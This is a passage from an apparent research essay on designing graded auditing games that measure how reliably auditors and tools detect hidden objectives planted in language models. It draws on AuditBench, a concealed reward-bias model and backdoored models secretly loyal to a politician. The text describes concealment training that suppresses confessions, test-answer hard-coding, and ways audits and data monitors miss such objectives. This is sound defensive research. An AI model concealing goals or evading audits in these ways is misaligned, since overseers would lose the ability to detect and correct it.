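Blank models therefore need the same training as the planted models, except for the objective, and there must be enough of them to estimate the false-alarm rate. A method that raises no false alarm on two blank models could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 78%, at 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a rule for larger samples. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, and n is above 30, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n. By this rule, it takes 60 blank models without a false alarm to show that the false-alarm rate is below about 5%. Armbruster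 and Pry also recommend 60 blank measurements for a manufacturer establishing a detection limit, and 20 for a laboratory checking one.

### Audits that end in success or failure

When the outcome is simply that the auditor found the objective or did not, the referee needs a curve. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, give the general form used in psychophysics. In the notation of an audit, it is

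P(s) = g + (1 − g − l) · F(s)

P(s) is the probability that the audit succeeds at strength s. F(s) describes how well the method itself works, and rises from 0 to 1 as the objective gets stronger. The guess rate g is the success rate when there is nothing to find. The lapse rate l is the failure rate that remains however strong the objective is.

F has a simple form for an auditor who reads n relevant responses and recognises the behaviour at first sight. If s is the expression rate and clean models never show the behaviour, then

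F(s) = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

With 50 responses, the chance F that at least one expresses the hidden objective is 92% at an expression rate of 5% and 39% at a rate of 1%. An auditor who reads twice as many responses can do equally well at about half the expression rate.

The agent in AuditBench submits ten guesses and wins if any of them is right, so g, the chance of naming the objective by luck, can be high. A list of ten common faults will often include flattery, even if nobody planted it, but will hardly ever include needless decimal places. The referee can measure g for each objective by auditing blank models and marking the guesses as if the objective were there. If flattery is among the guesses in 30% of audits of blank models and 65% of audits of a model planted with it, the method's detection rate, corrected for guessing, is (0.65 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or 50%.

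This correction has two weaknesses. The original model may already have some of the fault, a problem that Sheshadri and colleagues list among the limitations of AuditBench. The formula also assumes that guessing does not depend on strength, but *Fitting the psychometric function* reports that several experimenters have disproved this for human observers. Faint evidence could likewise make an auditing agent's guesses better or worse.

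In psychophysics, a typical lapse is a blink at the wrong moment, but auditing agents lapse in other ways. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent a tool for continuing raw text, and in two thirds of the runs the agent never used it. One audited model became more enthusiastic as conversations went on, and agents misread this as sycophancy even though the summaries they were given described it directly. A stronger objective would not necessarily prevent either failure.

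Ignoring lapses can distort the whole curve. In an example from Wichmann and Hill, an observer answers 49 trials correctly at the highest stimulus level, then blinks on the 50th and guesses wrongly. If the fitted curve has to reach 100%, this one error reduces its slope from 1.045 to 0.560. If the fit allows for a small lapse rate, the slope stays almost the same, at 1.062.

Wichmann and Hill cap the lapse rate, l, at 0.06 and treat anything higher as a sign that the observer needs encouragement or replacement. That cap would be far too low for auditing agents. Anthropic's investigator agent solved the 2025 game in only 13% of runs. If the objective in that game was already strong enough for the curve to have levelled off, l is about 0.87, and the agent has no detection limit at 80% reliability. The pooled runs, at 42%, would have none either. But if the curve had not levelled off, the agent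 would do better on a more blatant version. Results at one strength are not enough to tell which is true, so a graded game should include at least one version that is almost impossible to miss.

Lapses also raise the detection limit of a method that works well. Without guesses or lapses, the auditor who reads 50 responses reaches 80% reliability at an expression rate of 3.2%. If g is 0.05 and l is 0.15, F has to reach 94%, and the limit rises to 5.4%.

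### What counts as finding the objective?

An auditor can notice that something is wrong with a model, name the behaviour, or name the objective behind the behaviour. Each outcome has its own detection curve. *Spilling the Beans* (2025), which interrogates models given a hidden objective in their instructions, makes a similar distinction between classifying whether a model is pursuing such an objective and getting it to reveal what the objective is.

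Laboratories also distinguish detecting a substance from measuring it. Armbruster and Pry define a limit of quantitation, the lowest concentration at which a test can measure the amount with acceptable accuracy. This limit is at least as high as the limit of detection and can be much higher.

In AuditBench, agents failed to name one model's hidden behaviour despite having a relevant clue. The model writes code that fakes success by hard-coding the answers to test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, which is the right area, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

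For the reward-bias objective, the gap between naming a behaviour and naming the objective could be larger. An auditor who notices only that the model adds chocolate to recipes has found one strange behaviour, and probably needs to find several otherwise unrelated biases before suspecting that the model's objective is to score well with a reward model.

Suppose the auditor reads ten relevant responses for each of five biases, clean models never show these biases, and seeing three of them is enough to suggest the objective. At an expression rate of 5%, the auditor has a 92% chance of seeing at least one bias but only a 32% chance of seeing at least three. The detection limit at 80% reliability is about 3% for seeing one bias and about 11% for seeing three. The 11% limit is a best case for identifying the objective, because it assumes that every auditor who sees three biases infers it correctly.

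Scores from different endpoints are not comparable. Anthropic reports that its red-teaming agent, which holds hundreds of exploratory conversations with a model, uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. This is not evidence that it is better than the investigator agent, which had to name an objective and worked on a different model.

Each endpoint also needs its own false-alarm rate. The documents-only model is a good blank for testing whether auditors can name the objective, but a poor one for testing whether they notice that something is wrong, because its training was also unusual.

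### How many responses does an auditor need?

If clean models never show the behaviour, seeing it once is enough to distinguish a model from them. The chance of missing a behaviour with rate p in n independent responses is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. For a rate of 1%, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact figure of 299 prompts.

Here p is the rate among the responses the auditor reads. If the model adds chocolate to 5% of recipes and one conversation in 100 asks for a recipe, an auditor who asks only for recipes needs about 60 responses, and one who reads ordinary conversations needs about 6,000.

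Too few responses can also make a weak behaviour look absent. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) calls this an empty-tail artifact. In its experiment, a tool was supposed to fail at random at various low rates. At the three lowest rates, from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, none of the 90 test cells contained a failure. Each cell had only 50 trials, so even at a rate of one in 1,000, about 95% of cells should have no failures. A detection curve that drops to zero at the lowest strengths might only mean that the auditor read too few responses. The referee should check how often the behaviour appeared in the responses the auditor saw.

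The arithmetic changes if clean models sometimes show the behaviour too. One sighting then proves little, and the auditor has to show that the suspect model does it more often. *Statistical primer* gives an approximate formula for the number of responses needed from each of two groups. With a two-sided error rate of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it is

n = [1.960 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

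where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and m is their average. It gives these results:

| Rate in clean model | Rate in suspect model | Responses needed from each model |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 |
| 2% | 3% | 3,825 |
| 2% | 2.5% | 13,800 |
| 20.7% | 22.7% | 6,670 |

In the first three rows, the auditor needs more responses as the excess over the clean rate gets smaller. Random error in a measured rate shrinks with the square root of the number of responses. Detecting a difference half as large requires halving the random error, which takes four times as many responses. The increases in the table are slightly smaller, at 3.4 and 3.6 times, because rates closer to zero vary less. When the clean rate is zero, halving the behaviour's rate only doubles the number of responses needed.

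The last row uses the clean rate of a quirk described earlier, bringing up submarines in answers to military questions. The excess is two percentage points, as in the first row, but detecting it takes almost six times as many responses because the clean rate is much higher. For a given excess, biases that clean models never show therefore take the fewest responses to detect.

An auditor can collect fewer responses by measuring the clean model once, thoroughly, and reusing the result. If the clean model's rate of 2% is known almost exactly, about 480 responses from the suspect model are enough to detect a rate of 4%.

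These figures assume that the auditor already knows what to count, which a blue team does not. Suppose the auditor has software that counts 1,000 candidate features in every response, one of which is the planted behaviour. The auditor can keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% by dividing the error rate allowed for each feature by 1,000. This raises the number of responses needed in the first row from 1,140 to about 3,500, so testing 1,000 features takes only about three times as many responses as testing one. The search fails, however, if the right feature is not on the list.

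Better questions can help an auditor more than extra responses. Kaur compares procedures by how often they draw out harmful behaviour from a risky model and from an acceptable one. If the rates are 90% and 10%, a single clean result is nine times as likely to come from the acceptable model. A fixed set of prompts with rates of 0.1% and 0.05% needs about 4,400 clean answers for equally strong evidence. If the rates are 90% and 85%, a clean result is only 1.5 times as likely to come from the acceptable model, even though the procedure still detects nine risky models in ten. An auditing method's success rate on models with planted objectives therefore means little unless we also know how often it flags models without them.

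### How many audits does a curve need?

Each point on a detection curve is a success rate, which is imprecise when estimated from only a few audits. On one model opposed to AI regulation, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with a sparse autoencoder and 1 of 16 without it. The 95% intervals for the true success rates are about 28% to 72% with the tool and 1% to 28% without it. Sixteen runs were enough to suggest that the tool helped, but too few to determine whether the agent succeeds in a third or two thirds of audits when using it.

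These intervals use the Wilson method. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends either this method or a simple Bayesian interval for small samples. The textbook method assumes that the average follows a bell curve, and it is unreliable near 0% and 100%. For 0 successes in 16 runs, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval goes up to 19%. In the paper's simulations, textbook 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 data points.

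To show that a method is at least 80% reliable, the lower end of the Wilson interval must be above 80%. That requires all 16 runs to succeed in a set of 16, or at least 88 in a set of 100. A hundred runs also estimate a success rate near 50% to within about ten percentage points. At a hundred runs for each strength, a reasonable curve with five strengths takes about 500 audits, plus the audits of blank models. Investigator agents can run that many, which is more than human teams can do.

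Repeated audits of one model are also less informative than audits of separately trained models. An agent might find the chocolate objective in 19 of 20 runs because that model happens to mention reward models when someone asks about cooking. Another 20 runs would pick up the same quirk, so they would not show how often the agent finds the objective in other models. Clinical laboratories have the same problem. *Translation of proteomic biomarkers into FDA approved cancer diagnostics* warns that detection limits from repeated blank measurements within a single run are often too optimistic and are not achieved in daily use. Armbruster and Pry expect manufacturers to use at least two instruments and two batches of chemicals.

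A standard formula gives the number of independent audits that N audits are worth, if each model is audited k times:

effective number = N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here ρ measures how similar the results on the same model are, from 0 (no more similar than results on different models) to 1 (identical). Suppose ρ is 0.3. Auditing five models 20 times each gives 100 audits, but these are equivalent to only about 15 independent ones, and further audits of the same five models would always leave that number below 17. Auditing 50 models twice each also takes 100 audits, which are equivalent to about 77 independent ones.

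Nobody has published a value of ρ for models with the same planted objective, so estimating it would require a pilot with a few models. A red team that scales one adapter to five strengths has in effect trained one model, and any accident of that training run could affect the whole curve. It would be better to train several adapters, with different random seeds and different samples of the training data, and scale each of them. *Establishment and Application of a Quantitative Lipemia Index* reports a comparable laboratory design, with five separate preparations of the blank and five of a weak sample, each measured twice a day on seven days.

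### Fixed levels or a staircase?

The referee can choose all the strengths in advance or use each result to choose the next one. Psychophysicists call the fixed design the method of constant stimuli. *Empirical validation of QUEST+ in PSE and JND estimations* (Paire, Hillairet de Boisferon and Paeye, 2022) points out that this method has the advantage of being able to trace the full curve. However, it uses many trials on levels where the answer is almost always yes or almost always no.

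An adaptive staircase concentrates trials near the limit. *PSYCHOACOUSTICS*, a paper on software for hearing tests, describes the common version, in which two correct answers in a row make the sound fainter and one wrong answer makes it louder. The staircase settles where a step down is as likely as a step up. If P is the chance of a correct answer, that happens when P² = 1/2, so P is 70.7%. An audit could require three successes in a row before each step down, which gives P³ = 1/2 and a P of 79.4%, close to the 80% reliability used as an example here.

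Fixed-level and staircase designs can give similar results with human subjects. *Olfactory Thresholds of the U.S. Population of Home-Dwelling Older Adults* cites a comparison of smell tests in which thresholds from the two methods correlated at 0.84. Test-retest reliability was also similar, at 0.79 for fixed levels and 0.82 for staircases.

Staircases have particular problems in auditing. The agent in the 2025 game would almost never succeed three times in a row, so the staircase would rise to the strongest version and stay there. A staircase also assumes that stronger objectives are easier to find. That assumption may be false if weaker objectives are also less well concealed, and the staircase could then converge on the wrong strength or fail to converge. With fixed levels, the referee would see the detection rate dip as strength increased.

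An auditor who knows that every model in a staircase has a planted objective has good reason to report a finding every time. *A novel bias-free approach for robust perceptual threshold estimation* found that a staircase with blank trials mixed in gave lower thresholds for human observers than the classic version did. A referee can likewise randomly insert models with no planted objective and ignore their results when setting the next strength.

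For a first graded game, fixed levels are the safer choice. The referee could run about 20 audits at each strength, spread over several trained models, to see roughly what shape the curve has and how high it rises. If it rises steadily past 80%, most of the remaining audits can go to the two strengths on either side of that point. The referee should set this rule before the game starts, because stopping as soon as a method looks good would make its detection limit look too low.

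Human auditors need a different arrangement, because each team can audit only one version. Four teams, as in the 2025 game, could produce one result at each of four strengths. Those results would be useful for checking whether the agents miss things that people notice, but they would be far too few to draw a curve.

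## What happens when concealment is trained harder or the training data is diluted?

Nobody has yet measured a detection curve for a hidden objective, but three experiments have varied something close to the objective's strength. AuditBench gives every hidden behaviour two kinds of concealment training. The rebuilt 2025 model was audited with the same techniques after each stage of training. In a study of models with a secret political loyalty, researchers mixed the same harmful examples into growing amounts of ordinary conversation. In each case, the audit's difficulty changed in ways that a standard measurement of the expression rate would not have predicted.

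### AuditBench's overall results

AuditBench's 56 models fall into four groups of 14, one for each combination of planting method and concealment training. An investigator agent audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 audits. With the default set, the agent can only chat with the model and write its standing instructions. Each of the other 12 sets adds one tool.

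With the default set of tools, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of audits. Three tools each raised this to more than half: scaffolded text completion (58.0%), scaffolded user sampling (53.2%) and scaffolded prefilling (51.6%). In a scaffolded tool, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, the audited model continues each one, and the agent reads the results. In text completion, the audited model continues plain text with no chat format. User sampling is the user-message form of persona sampling.

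User sampling, which has the model write user messages, worked especially well on a model that gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. The default agent rarely noticed this behaviour, and no white-box tool helped. With user sampling, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tried making the same claim. It found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of the document-trained version and 14 of 16 audits of the demonstration-trained version, both with the weaker concealment training.

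The training method also made a large difference. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models trained on documents and then fine-tuned not to confess, compared with 22.2% for models trained on demonstrations and then on KTO. The two groups differ both in how the behaviour was planted and in how concealment was trained, so the gap of 29 percentage points is not the effect of concealment alone. Sheshadri and colleagues report that both factors had consistent effects across behaviours and tools.

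White-box tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models but lowered it on the harder ones. On models with KTO concealment, the agent's success rate with these tools averaged 3.5 points below the default for document-trained models and 3.8 points below it for demonstration-trained ones. In the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools, white-box and otherwise, did worse than the default, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

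These differences could be due to chance, because they are small and each group has only 14 models. If a tool's successes on one behaviour fell from 16 out of 16 to 8, its average would drop by 3.6 points. But the drop appears with both planting methods, which makes chance less likely. A developer who tested white-box tools only on the easiest models would probably have adopted them.

### What did the stronger concealment training change?

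AuditBench produces its two levels of concealment with two different training methods, so the levels may differ in more than strength. In the versions built on Qwen3-14B, for example, the KTO adapters have twice the rank of the fine-tuning adapters.

The confession rate is the obvious way to compare them. In March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts before concealment training and about 2% after KTO. The rate for demonstration-trained models fell from about 9% to about 1%. AuditBench's developers later found that, on average, 11.2% of the KTO training pairs wrongly taught the model to write the user's next message as part of its own answer. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the audits. The success rates above come from the retrained models, but the March confession rates predate the correction.

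The 9% is striking because nobody had yet trained those models to conceal anything. A model can only confess to a behaviour that it is able to describe, so roughly

confession rate = P(able to describe it) × P(describes it when asked, if able)

A low rate can mean that the model hides its behaviour well, or that it has little to reveal.

Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, suspect that KTO mainly reduces the model's ability to describe its behaviour. They studied AuditBench's document-trained models with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that puts a model's activations into words. They started the model's answer with a phrase, such as one about not revealing its secret goal, and used the tool to describe the activations at that point. The descriptions mentioned the hidden behaviour 32–41% of the time for models fine-tuned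 not to confess, but 5–6% for models trained with KTO. The rate was highest for models with no concealment training.

The KTO models also showed their behaviours more often in answers to ordinary requests, sometimes where they made no sense. One model, trained to have an animal welfare objective, was asked to tidy a sentence about restaurant prices. It did so, then suggested looking into where the restaurant gets its ingredients. KTO had made these objectives stronger, as measured by how often the behaviour appears in ordinary use, but the investigator agent found them less often. Some of the odd behaviour may come from the faulty data, if these tests used models trained before the correction.

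Prasanna and colleagues also tried to get confessions by training a "student" to imitate a suspect model's answers to ordinary requests, then questioning the student. Each student started from the same Llama model that AuditBench's developers had started from. Under the instructions that drew out the most confessions, the models fine-tuned not to confess still confessed 22% of the time on average, and their students 65%. The students' figure is somewhat generous because it uses whichever saved version of each student confessed most. But students of a model with no planted behaviour confessed at most 1.5% of the time for 12 of the 14 behaviours, so the imitation training itself did not create most of the confessions.

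The extra confessions helped an auditor that did not know what the hidden behaviour was. A language model given three replies and no list of possible behaviours identified at least the topic of the hidden behaviour in 78% of attempts with the students, compared with 38% with the original models.

The method barely worked on KTO models. The originals confessed 0.3% of the time and their students 7%. The originals may have lost the ability to describe their behaviour, or they may have passed on a stronger tendency to hide it. In some of the KTO students, confessions rose and then fell during training, which would fit a student that learned about the behaviour first and learned to hide it later. Prasanna and colleagues favour lost self-knowledge as the explanation, but they are not certain.

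Another method had similar trouble. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) trains an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it learned. Averaging the weights of pairs of training models gave the adapter more varied examples to learn from. On AuditBench's Qwen models, this raised the rate of correct descriptions by 3.7 to 7.3 percentage points in three of the four groups. In the fourth group, trained on documents and then with KTO, the rate rose by only 0.36 points. The relative gains imply starting rates of about 17–20% in the first three groups and about 8% in the fourth. Boëlle and colleagues suggest that models in the fourth group are too different from the 520 models used to train the adapter.

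Models trained with demonstrations followed by KTO were the hardest for the investigator agent to audit, while those trained with documents followed by KTO were the hardest for the self-description adapter. A referee therefore cannot use one order of difficulty for every method.

This affects the five-rung ladder proposed earlier, which requires the models on every rung to confess equally rarely. Two rungs could pass that check even if one model hides its objective and the other cannot describe it. The red team should also measure how often each model confesses before concealment training, and test afterwards whether its activations still reveal the objective.

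### Why do agents miss what their tools reveal?

AuditBench also tested the tools without the agent. A language model that knew the hidden behaviour read each tool's output and judged whether the output revealed the behaviour or pointed clearly towards it. Some tools did well on this test but gave the agent little help, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap.

One cause is that agents underuse good tools or use them badly. They often try a tool five to ten times and then return to ordinary conversation. With plain prefilling, they often start the answer with words that the model would probably have written anyway. Scaffolded text completion reliably reveals certain behaviours in document-trained models, but agents with the plain version of the tool found those behaviours in only about 15% of runs.

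Tools can also distract agents from what they would otherwise have found. Petri is an open-source program that holds automated conversations with a model and scores the transcripts. AuditBench ran about 318 of these conversations with each model and gave the agent summaries of the 50 that scored as most concerning or bizarre. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as default agents did. Half of them used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which default agents almost never raised. On the easiest models, Petri lowered the success rate by 5 points. Steering the model towards honesty lowered it by 11, because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

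The remaining cause is that the judge in the tool test was given the behaviour and only had to recognise evidence of it, while the agent had the harder task of working out the behaviour from the evidence. Some tools left the agent little to work out. On the model opposed to AI regulation, for example, it succeeded in 14 of 16 audits with an activation oracle and in 15 of 16 with scaffolded prefilling, compared with 1 of 16 by default.

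The gap would probably widen for weaker objectives, although nobody has tested this. As a behaviour becomes rarer, fewer of a tool's outputs contain evidence of it, while the number of misleading outputs stays about the same. Summaries chosen for being alarming could also leave out a mild objective, because a recipe with unnecessary chocolate is unlikely to be among the 50 most concerning conversations.

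For each audit, a graded game should therefore record whether the tool's output contained evidence of the objective and whether the agent named the objective. If evidence still appears at a 5% expression rate but the agent starts failing once the rate drops to 20%, the blue team needs a better agent more than a better tool.

### Are stronger behaviours easier to find?

AuditBench has most of the data needed to compare a behaviour's strength with auditors' success, but its published results do not relate the two. For each model, a classifier scored the behaviour from 0 to 10 in 50 conversations designed to bring it out. The developers also published the auditing agent's success rate for every model and tool.

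The comparison would be hard to interpret even with the two sets of figures side by side, because the score combines how often the behaviour appears with how severe it is. An average of 5 could describe a model that shows the behaviour moderately in every conversation, or one that shows it to an extreme degree in half of them and not at all in the rest. AuditBench also did not match expression rates across the training methods, so some of the difference between the groups may come from differences in expression.

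Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent could detect flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion through conversation alone, because these appear in nearly every response. It often missed behaviours that appear only in particular contexts, such as a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

Prasanna and colleagues measured this contrast in the document-trained models fine-tuned not to confess. The share of ordinary answers that showed the behaviour ranged from about 0.01% for the model that favours Anthropic researchers to over 80% for the one that flatters. The correlation between the logarithm of this share and how often the students confessed was between 0.60 and 0.86, depending on the instructions. With only 14 behaviours, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.60 runs from about 0.10 to 0.86.

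But the visible examples do not seem to cause the confessions. When Prasanna and colleagues removed every answer that openly showed the behaviour and trained new students on the rest, confession rates did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that frequent behaviours may also be more prominent in the model's internals, and so affect answers in less visible ways.

If this is right, a red team that makes one objective rarer may not make it harder to find by this method. That depends on whether the internal trace shrinks along with the visible behaviour. Comparing flattery with a loyalty to Russia cannot settle this, because the two differ in much more than frequency.

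### The rebuilt model before and after concealment training

The rebuilt reward-bias model allows a closer comparison because its objective stayed the same while its concealment changed. After each training stage, Sheshadri and colleagues ran persona sampling 100 times in each of its two forms, user messages and third-person passages.

Both forms revealed the objective after the document stage and again after the preference stage, and third-person passages worked better. Concealment training then almost completely stopped both forms from working, while barely changing the expression rate.

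The test with user messages was too small to show that the rebuilt model conceals its objective better than the original. If the rebuilt model's true rate were the same as the original's 1.2%, 100 samples would contain no revelations about 30% of the time. The difference for third-person passages is real, because at the original's rate of 11.4%, the chance of no revelations would be less than one in 100,000.

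The concealment training hides the reason for the behaviour more than the behaviour itself. In one conversation, a user noticed that the model gave a probability both as odds and as a percentage, and ended its answer with documentary recommendations. Before concealment training, the model explained that reward models rate such features highly. Afterwards, it said it found the odds format helpful. An auditor could still see the same strange behaviours but would have to work out what they had in common.

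The third-person test also relied on the auditor already knowing something about the assistant's behaviour. In the published example, the passage begins by stating that the assistant puts chocolate in recipes inappropriately, which an auditor could write only after noticing the chocolate. The model then has to supply the cause. Before concealment training, it wrote about reward models and the low scores they give to answers that admit flaws. Afterwards, it wrote about optimising for user satisfaction.

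One internal sign of the biases remained in the finished model. The sparse autoencoder feature linked to them was among the 20 with the highest total activation at the point where the assistant's answer begins. But Sheshadri and colleagues did not run an auditing game, and they say they are unsure whether finding this feature would have helped a team.

Harder concealment training should raise the detection limit most for methods that rely on the model explaining itself, and least for methods that count its actions. This is an inference from one model with one objective.

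### Diluting the training data

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained Qwen models of three sizes to be secretly loyal to a particular politician. When a user with extreme views wants to take harmful action that would help this politician, the models encourage it. In other conversations, they behave like normal assistants.

They then trained three more versions of the middle-sized model, which has 7 billion parameters. Poisoned examples, the conversations that train the loyalty, made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the training data, and the rest was ordinary conversation.

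Lamerton and Roger halved the poisoned share of the data by roughly doubling the total amount, so each version was still trained on poisoned examples about 48,000 times.

The expression rates were 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5%, from the least diluted version to the most. Each rate comes from 200 test conversations and has a 95% interval about 14 percentage points wide, so there is no clear trend. The result agrees with Wang and colleagues' sweep of poisoned fractions, but it does not show what would happen if the model saw fewer poisoned examples.

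A separate test in the same study did vary the number of training examples, but with a much simpler behaviour. Lamerton and Roger trained the 7-billion-parameter model to reply with a fixed sentence whenever it saw a fixed phrase. The response rate rose sharply between 640 and 832 examples and reached 100% by 896. A red team that wanted a version with a 20% response rate would have to stop training within that narrow range.

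The model also produced the sentence on 21% of inputs without the phrase after about 1,024 examples, but on only 1% after 16,000. An auditor whose prompts resemble the ones in this test would need 13 responses for a 95% chance of seeing the sentence at least once in the first case, and about 300 in the second. Training on more examples can therefore make a behaviour harder to find by chance, because the model learns more precisely when to show it.

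### How much does the auditor know in advance?

Lamerton and Roger also varied what the auditor knew, from a general suspicion to a full description of the loyalty:

1. Models can have hidden objectives.
2. Models can also have secret loyalties.
3. The auditor knows everything in level 2, and when this loyalty becomes active.
4. The auditor knows everything in level 2, and which politician it favours, but not when it becomes active.
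5. The auditor knows both the politician and when the loyalty becomes active.

At each level, they made 150 attempts per model to expose the loyalty. They used five black-box techniques: direct questions, prefilled answers, prefilled private notes, plain text completion, and letting the model write both sides of a conversation. These are the results for the 7-billion model:

| Training data | Expression rate | Detections at levels 1–3 | Detections at level 4 | Detections at level 5 |
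|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiluted | 69.5% | 0 of 450 | 5 of 150 | 20 of 150 |
| 12.5% poisoned | 61.5% | 0 of 450 | 1 of 150 | 6 of 150 |
| 6.25% poisoned | 64.5% | 0 of 450 | 1 of 150 | 3 of 150 |
| 3.125% poisoned | 55.5% | 0 of 450 | 0 of 150 | 1 of 150 |

For the diluted versions, no technique succeeded in more than 3.3% (one in 30) of its attempts at levels 1 to 4. At level 5, the highest success rate was 10%.

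The counts need some caution because the paper gives two totals for confirmed detections across all models and levels, 103 in the detailed results and 71 in the text. The fall from six detections to three to one also involves too few successes to establish a trend. The difference between the undiluted model and the diluted ones at level 5 is much larger.

Automated conversations gave a similar result. With level 5 knowledge, Petri brought out the loyal behaviour in 10 of 20 conversations with the undiluted model, but in only 0, 3 and 0 of 20 with the three diluted versions. Yet the diluted models expressed the loyalty in more than half of the standard test conversations. The undiluted model was not part of the matched series, so dilution may not be the only reason for the difference. A referee who measured only the standard expression rate would have rated all four models about equally strong.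 In a graded game, the referee should also measure how often the objective appears in conversations that auditors produce.

Knowing the politician seems to have helped more than knowing when the loyalty becomes active. Across the three main model sizes, auditors made no detections in 450 attempts at level 3 and 21 in 450 at level 4. The scoring may account for some of this, because an answer counted as a confession only if it named the right politician, gave the right conditions and described the harmful encouragement. An auditor at level 1 who got the model to admit loyalty to "a political figure" would have scored nothing, although a real investigation would surely have continued from there.

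An auditor who knows more can also get false alarms, because detailed questions can lead a model into giving the expected answer. The five black-box techniques never produced a confirmed detection on the untrained models at any level. But in Petri's level 5 conversations, the smallest untrained model gave loyal-looking responses 70% of the time, compared with 40% for its trained counterpart.

Asking about the wrong politician is a useful check. Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 questions on the undiluted 7-billion-parameter model. They detected a loyalty in 18% of attempts when asking about the right politician and in 4–8% when asking about each of four others. A graded game could use decoys in the same way. For example, an auditor looking for the chocolate bias could ask equally leading questions about cinnamon.

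An auditor without this knowledge could try every combination of politician and condition. With 50 politicians, 20 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, that would take 20,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger therefore recommend narrowing the list first, starting with the most plausible threats.

A detection limit applies only to auditors with a stated level of prior knowledge. In the reward-bias game, the referee could tell one group of auditors only that a hidden objective may exist, another that it concerns reward models, and a third that it affects recipes. Each group would have its own detection curve. If the curves differ widely, a developer might gain more from better guesses about what could have gone wrong in training than from better auditing tools.

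### Monitoring the training data

An auditor with access to the training data can look for the poisoned examples directly. Lamerton and Roger took 100 random conversations from each diluted dataset and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations rated 5 were poisoned. The figures were three of five at 6.25% and one of three at 3.125%.

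Precision fell because there were fewer poisoned examples to find, not because the monitor became worse at recognising them. It raised two false alarms in each sample. On average, samples of this size would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations, so it caught roughly a third to a half of them each time.

If those rates held at greater dilution, about 16% of the top-rated conversations would be poisoned at a 1% share, and about 2% at a 0.1% share. The chance of catching at least one poisoned example in a sample of 100 would fall from about 34% at the 1% share to 4% at the 0.1% share. The auditor could make up for this by rating more conversations, but would then have to check more false alarms by hand. These are rough projections from nine correct flags and six false ones.

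Even so, the monitor found evidence at every dilution without any information about the loyalty, while the black-box techniques found none at levels 1 to 3. Lamerton and Roger note that a single flagged conversation can be enough to start an investigation. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* concludes in its abstract that black-box audits probably need to be combined with both data monitoring and white-box methods, although the study tested no white-box methods.

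Monitoring may work less well for other objectives. Unlike encouragement of political violence, a recipe with too much chocolate does not look alarming in a single conversation. To find the reward-bias objective in its preference data, a monitor would need to compare many conversations and identify what the preferred answers have in common.

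## Do interpretability tools respond to the strength of a behaviour or to how it was trained?

A graded game would fix the training method and vary the strength of the objective. Szablewski and colleagues instead varied the training method while holding the expression rate roughly constant. White-box tools still identified the behaviour much more easily in some models than in others, so a detection limit for one training method may not hold for another.

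The researchers planted three harmless behaviours in two open models of about a billion parameters each, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. The cake models treat eight false claims about baking as true, such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F. The Italian-food models favour Italian dishes in conversations about food, and the submarine models bring up submarines in military contexts. The collection contains 61 models that learned a behaviour from training data and 96 that learned one by imitating another model.

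### How the matching worked

Six of the seven training methods start from a finished model. They use DPO, demonstrations or documents, each either alone or with an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated training, builds the behaviour into an earlier stage. OLMo's training data is public, so Szablewski and colleagues could alter or add less than 2.5% of the roughly 378,000 pairs of answers used in its original preference training, then repeat that training. This is closer to how a real model might pick up a fault, because the behaviour has no separate round of training.

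Szablewski and colleagues used the integrated model's rate of each behaviour as the target. For the other methods, they adjusted the learning rate and the number of examples until a language-model judge found the behaviour at about that rate, then measured it again on new prompts. All the models in the main comparison came within six percentage points of the target except OLMo's two document-trained cake models, which fell six to seven points short.

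The training methods needed very different amounts of data to produce the behaviour at similar strength. OLMo reached roughly the same rate of false cake facts after training on 960 documents, on 2,688 preference pairs in a separate round of DPO, or on about 9,000 altered pairs spread through its original preference training.

Szablewski and colleagues checked the judge against labelled answers and found that it agreed with the labels 99% of the time for cakes and submarines but only 89% for Italian food, where it is partly a matter of opinion whether an answer shows a preference. They also gave ordinary answers from each model to an investigator that had not been told the behaviour. Most models' answers revealed almost nothing, but the investigator did fairly well on the OLMo models trained on submarine documents, so the main results leave those models out.

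A six-point margin allows proportionally larger differences when a behaviour is rare. OLMo's Italian-food models score between 9.2% and 14.5%, and the original model scores 3.0%. Their excess rates therefore range from about 6 to 12 points, which is almost a full rung on the ladder proposed earlier. Some of that spread is measurement noise, but a graded game should match models within a rung by the ratio of their excess rates and use more prompts on the lowest rungs.

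### Large differences at equal expression

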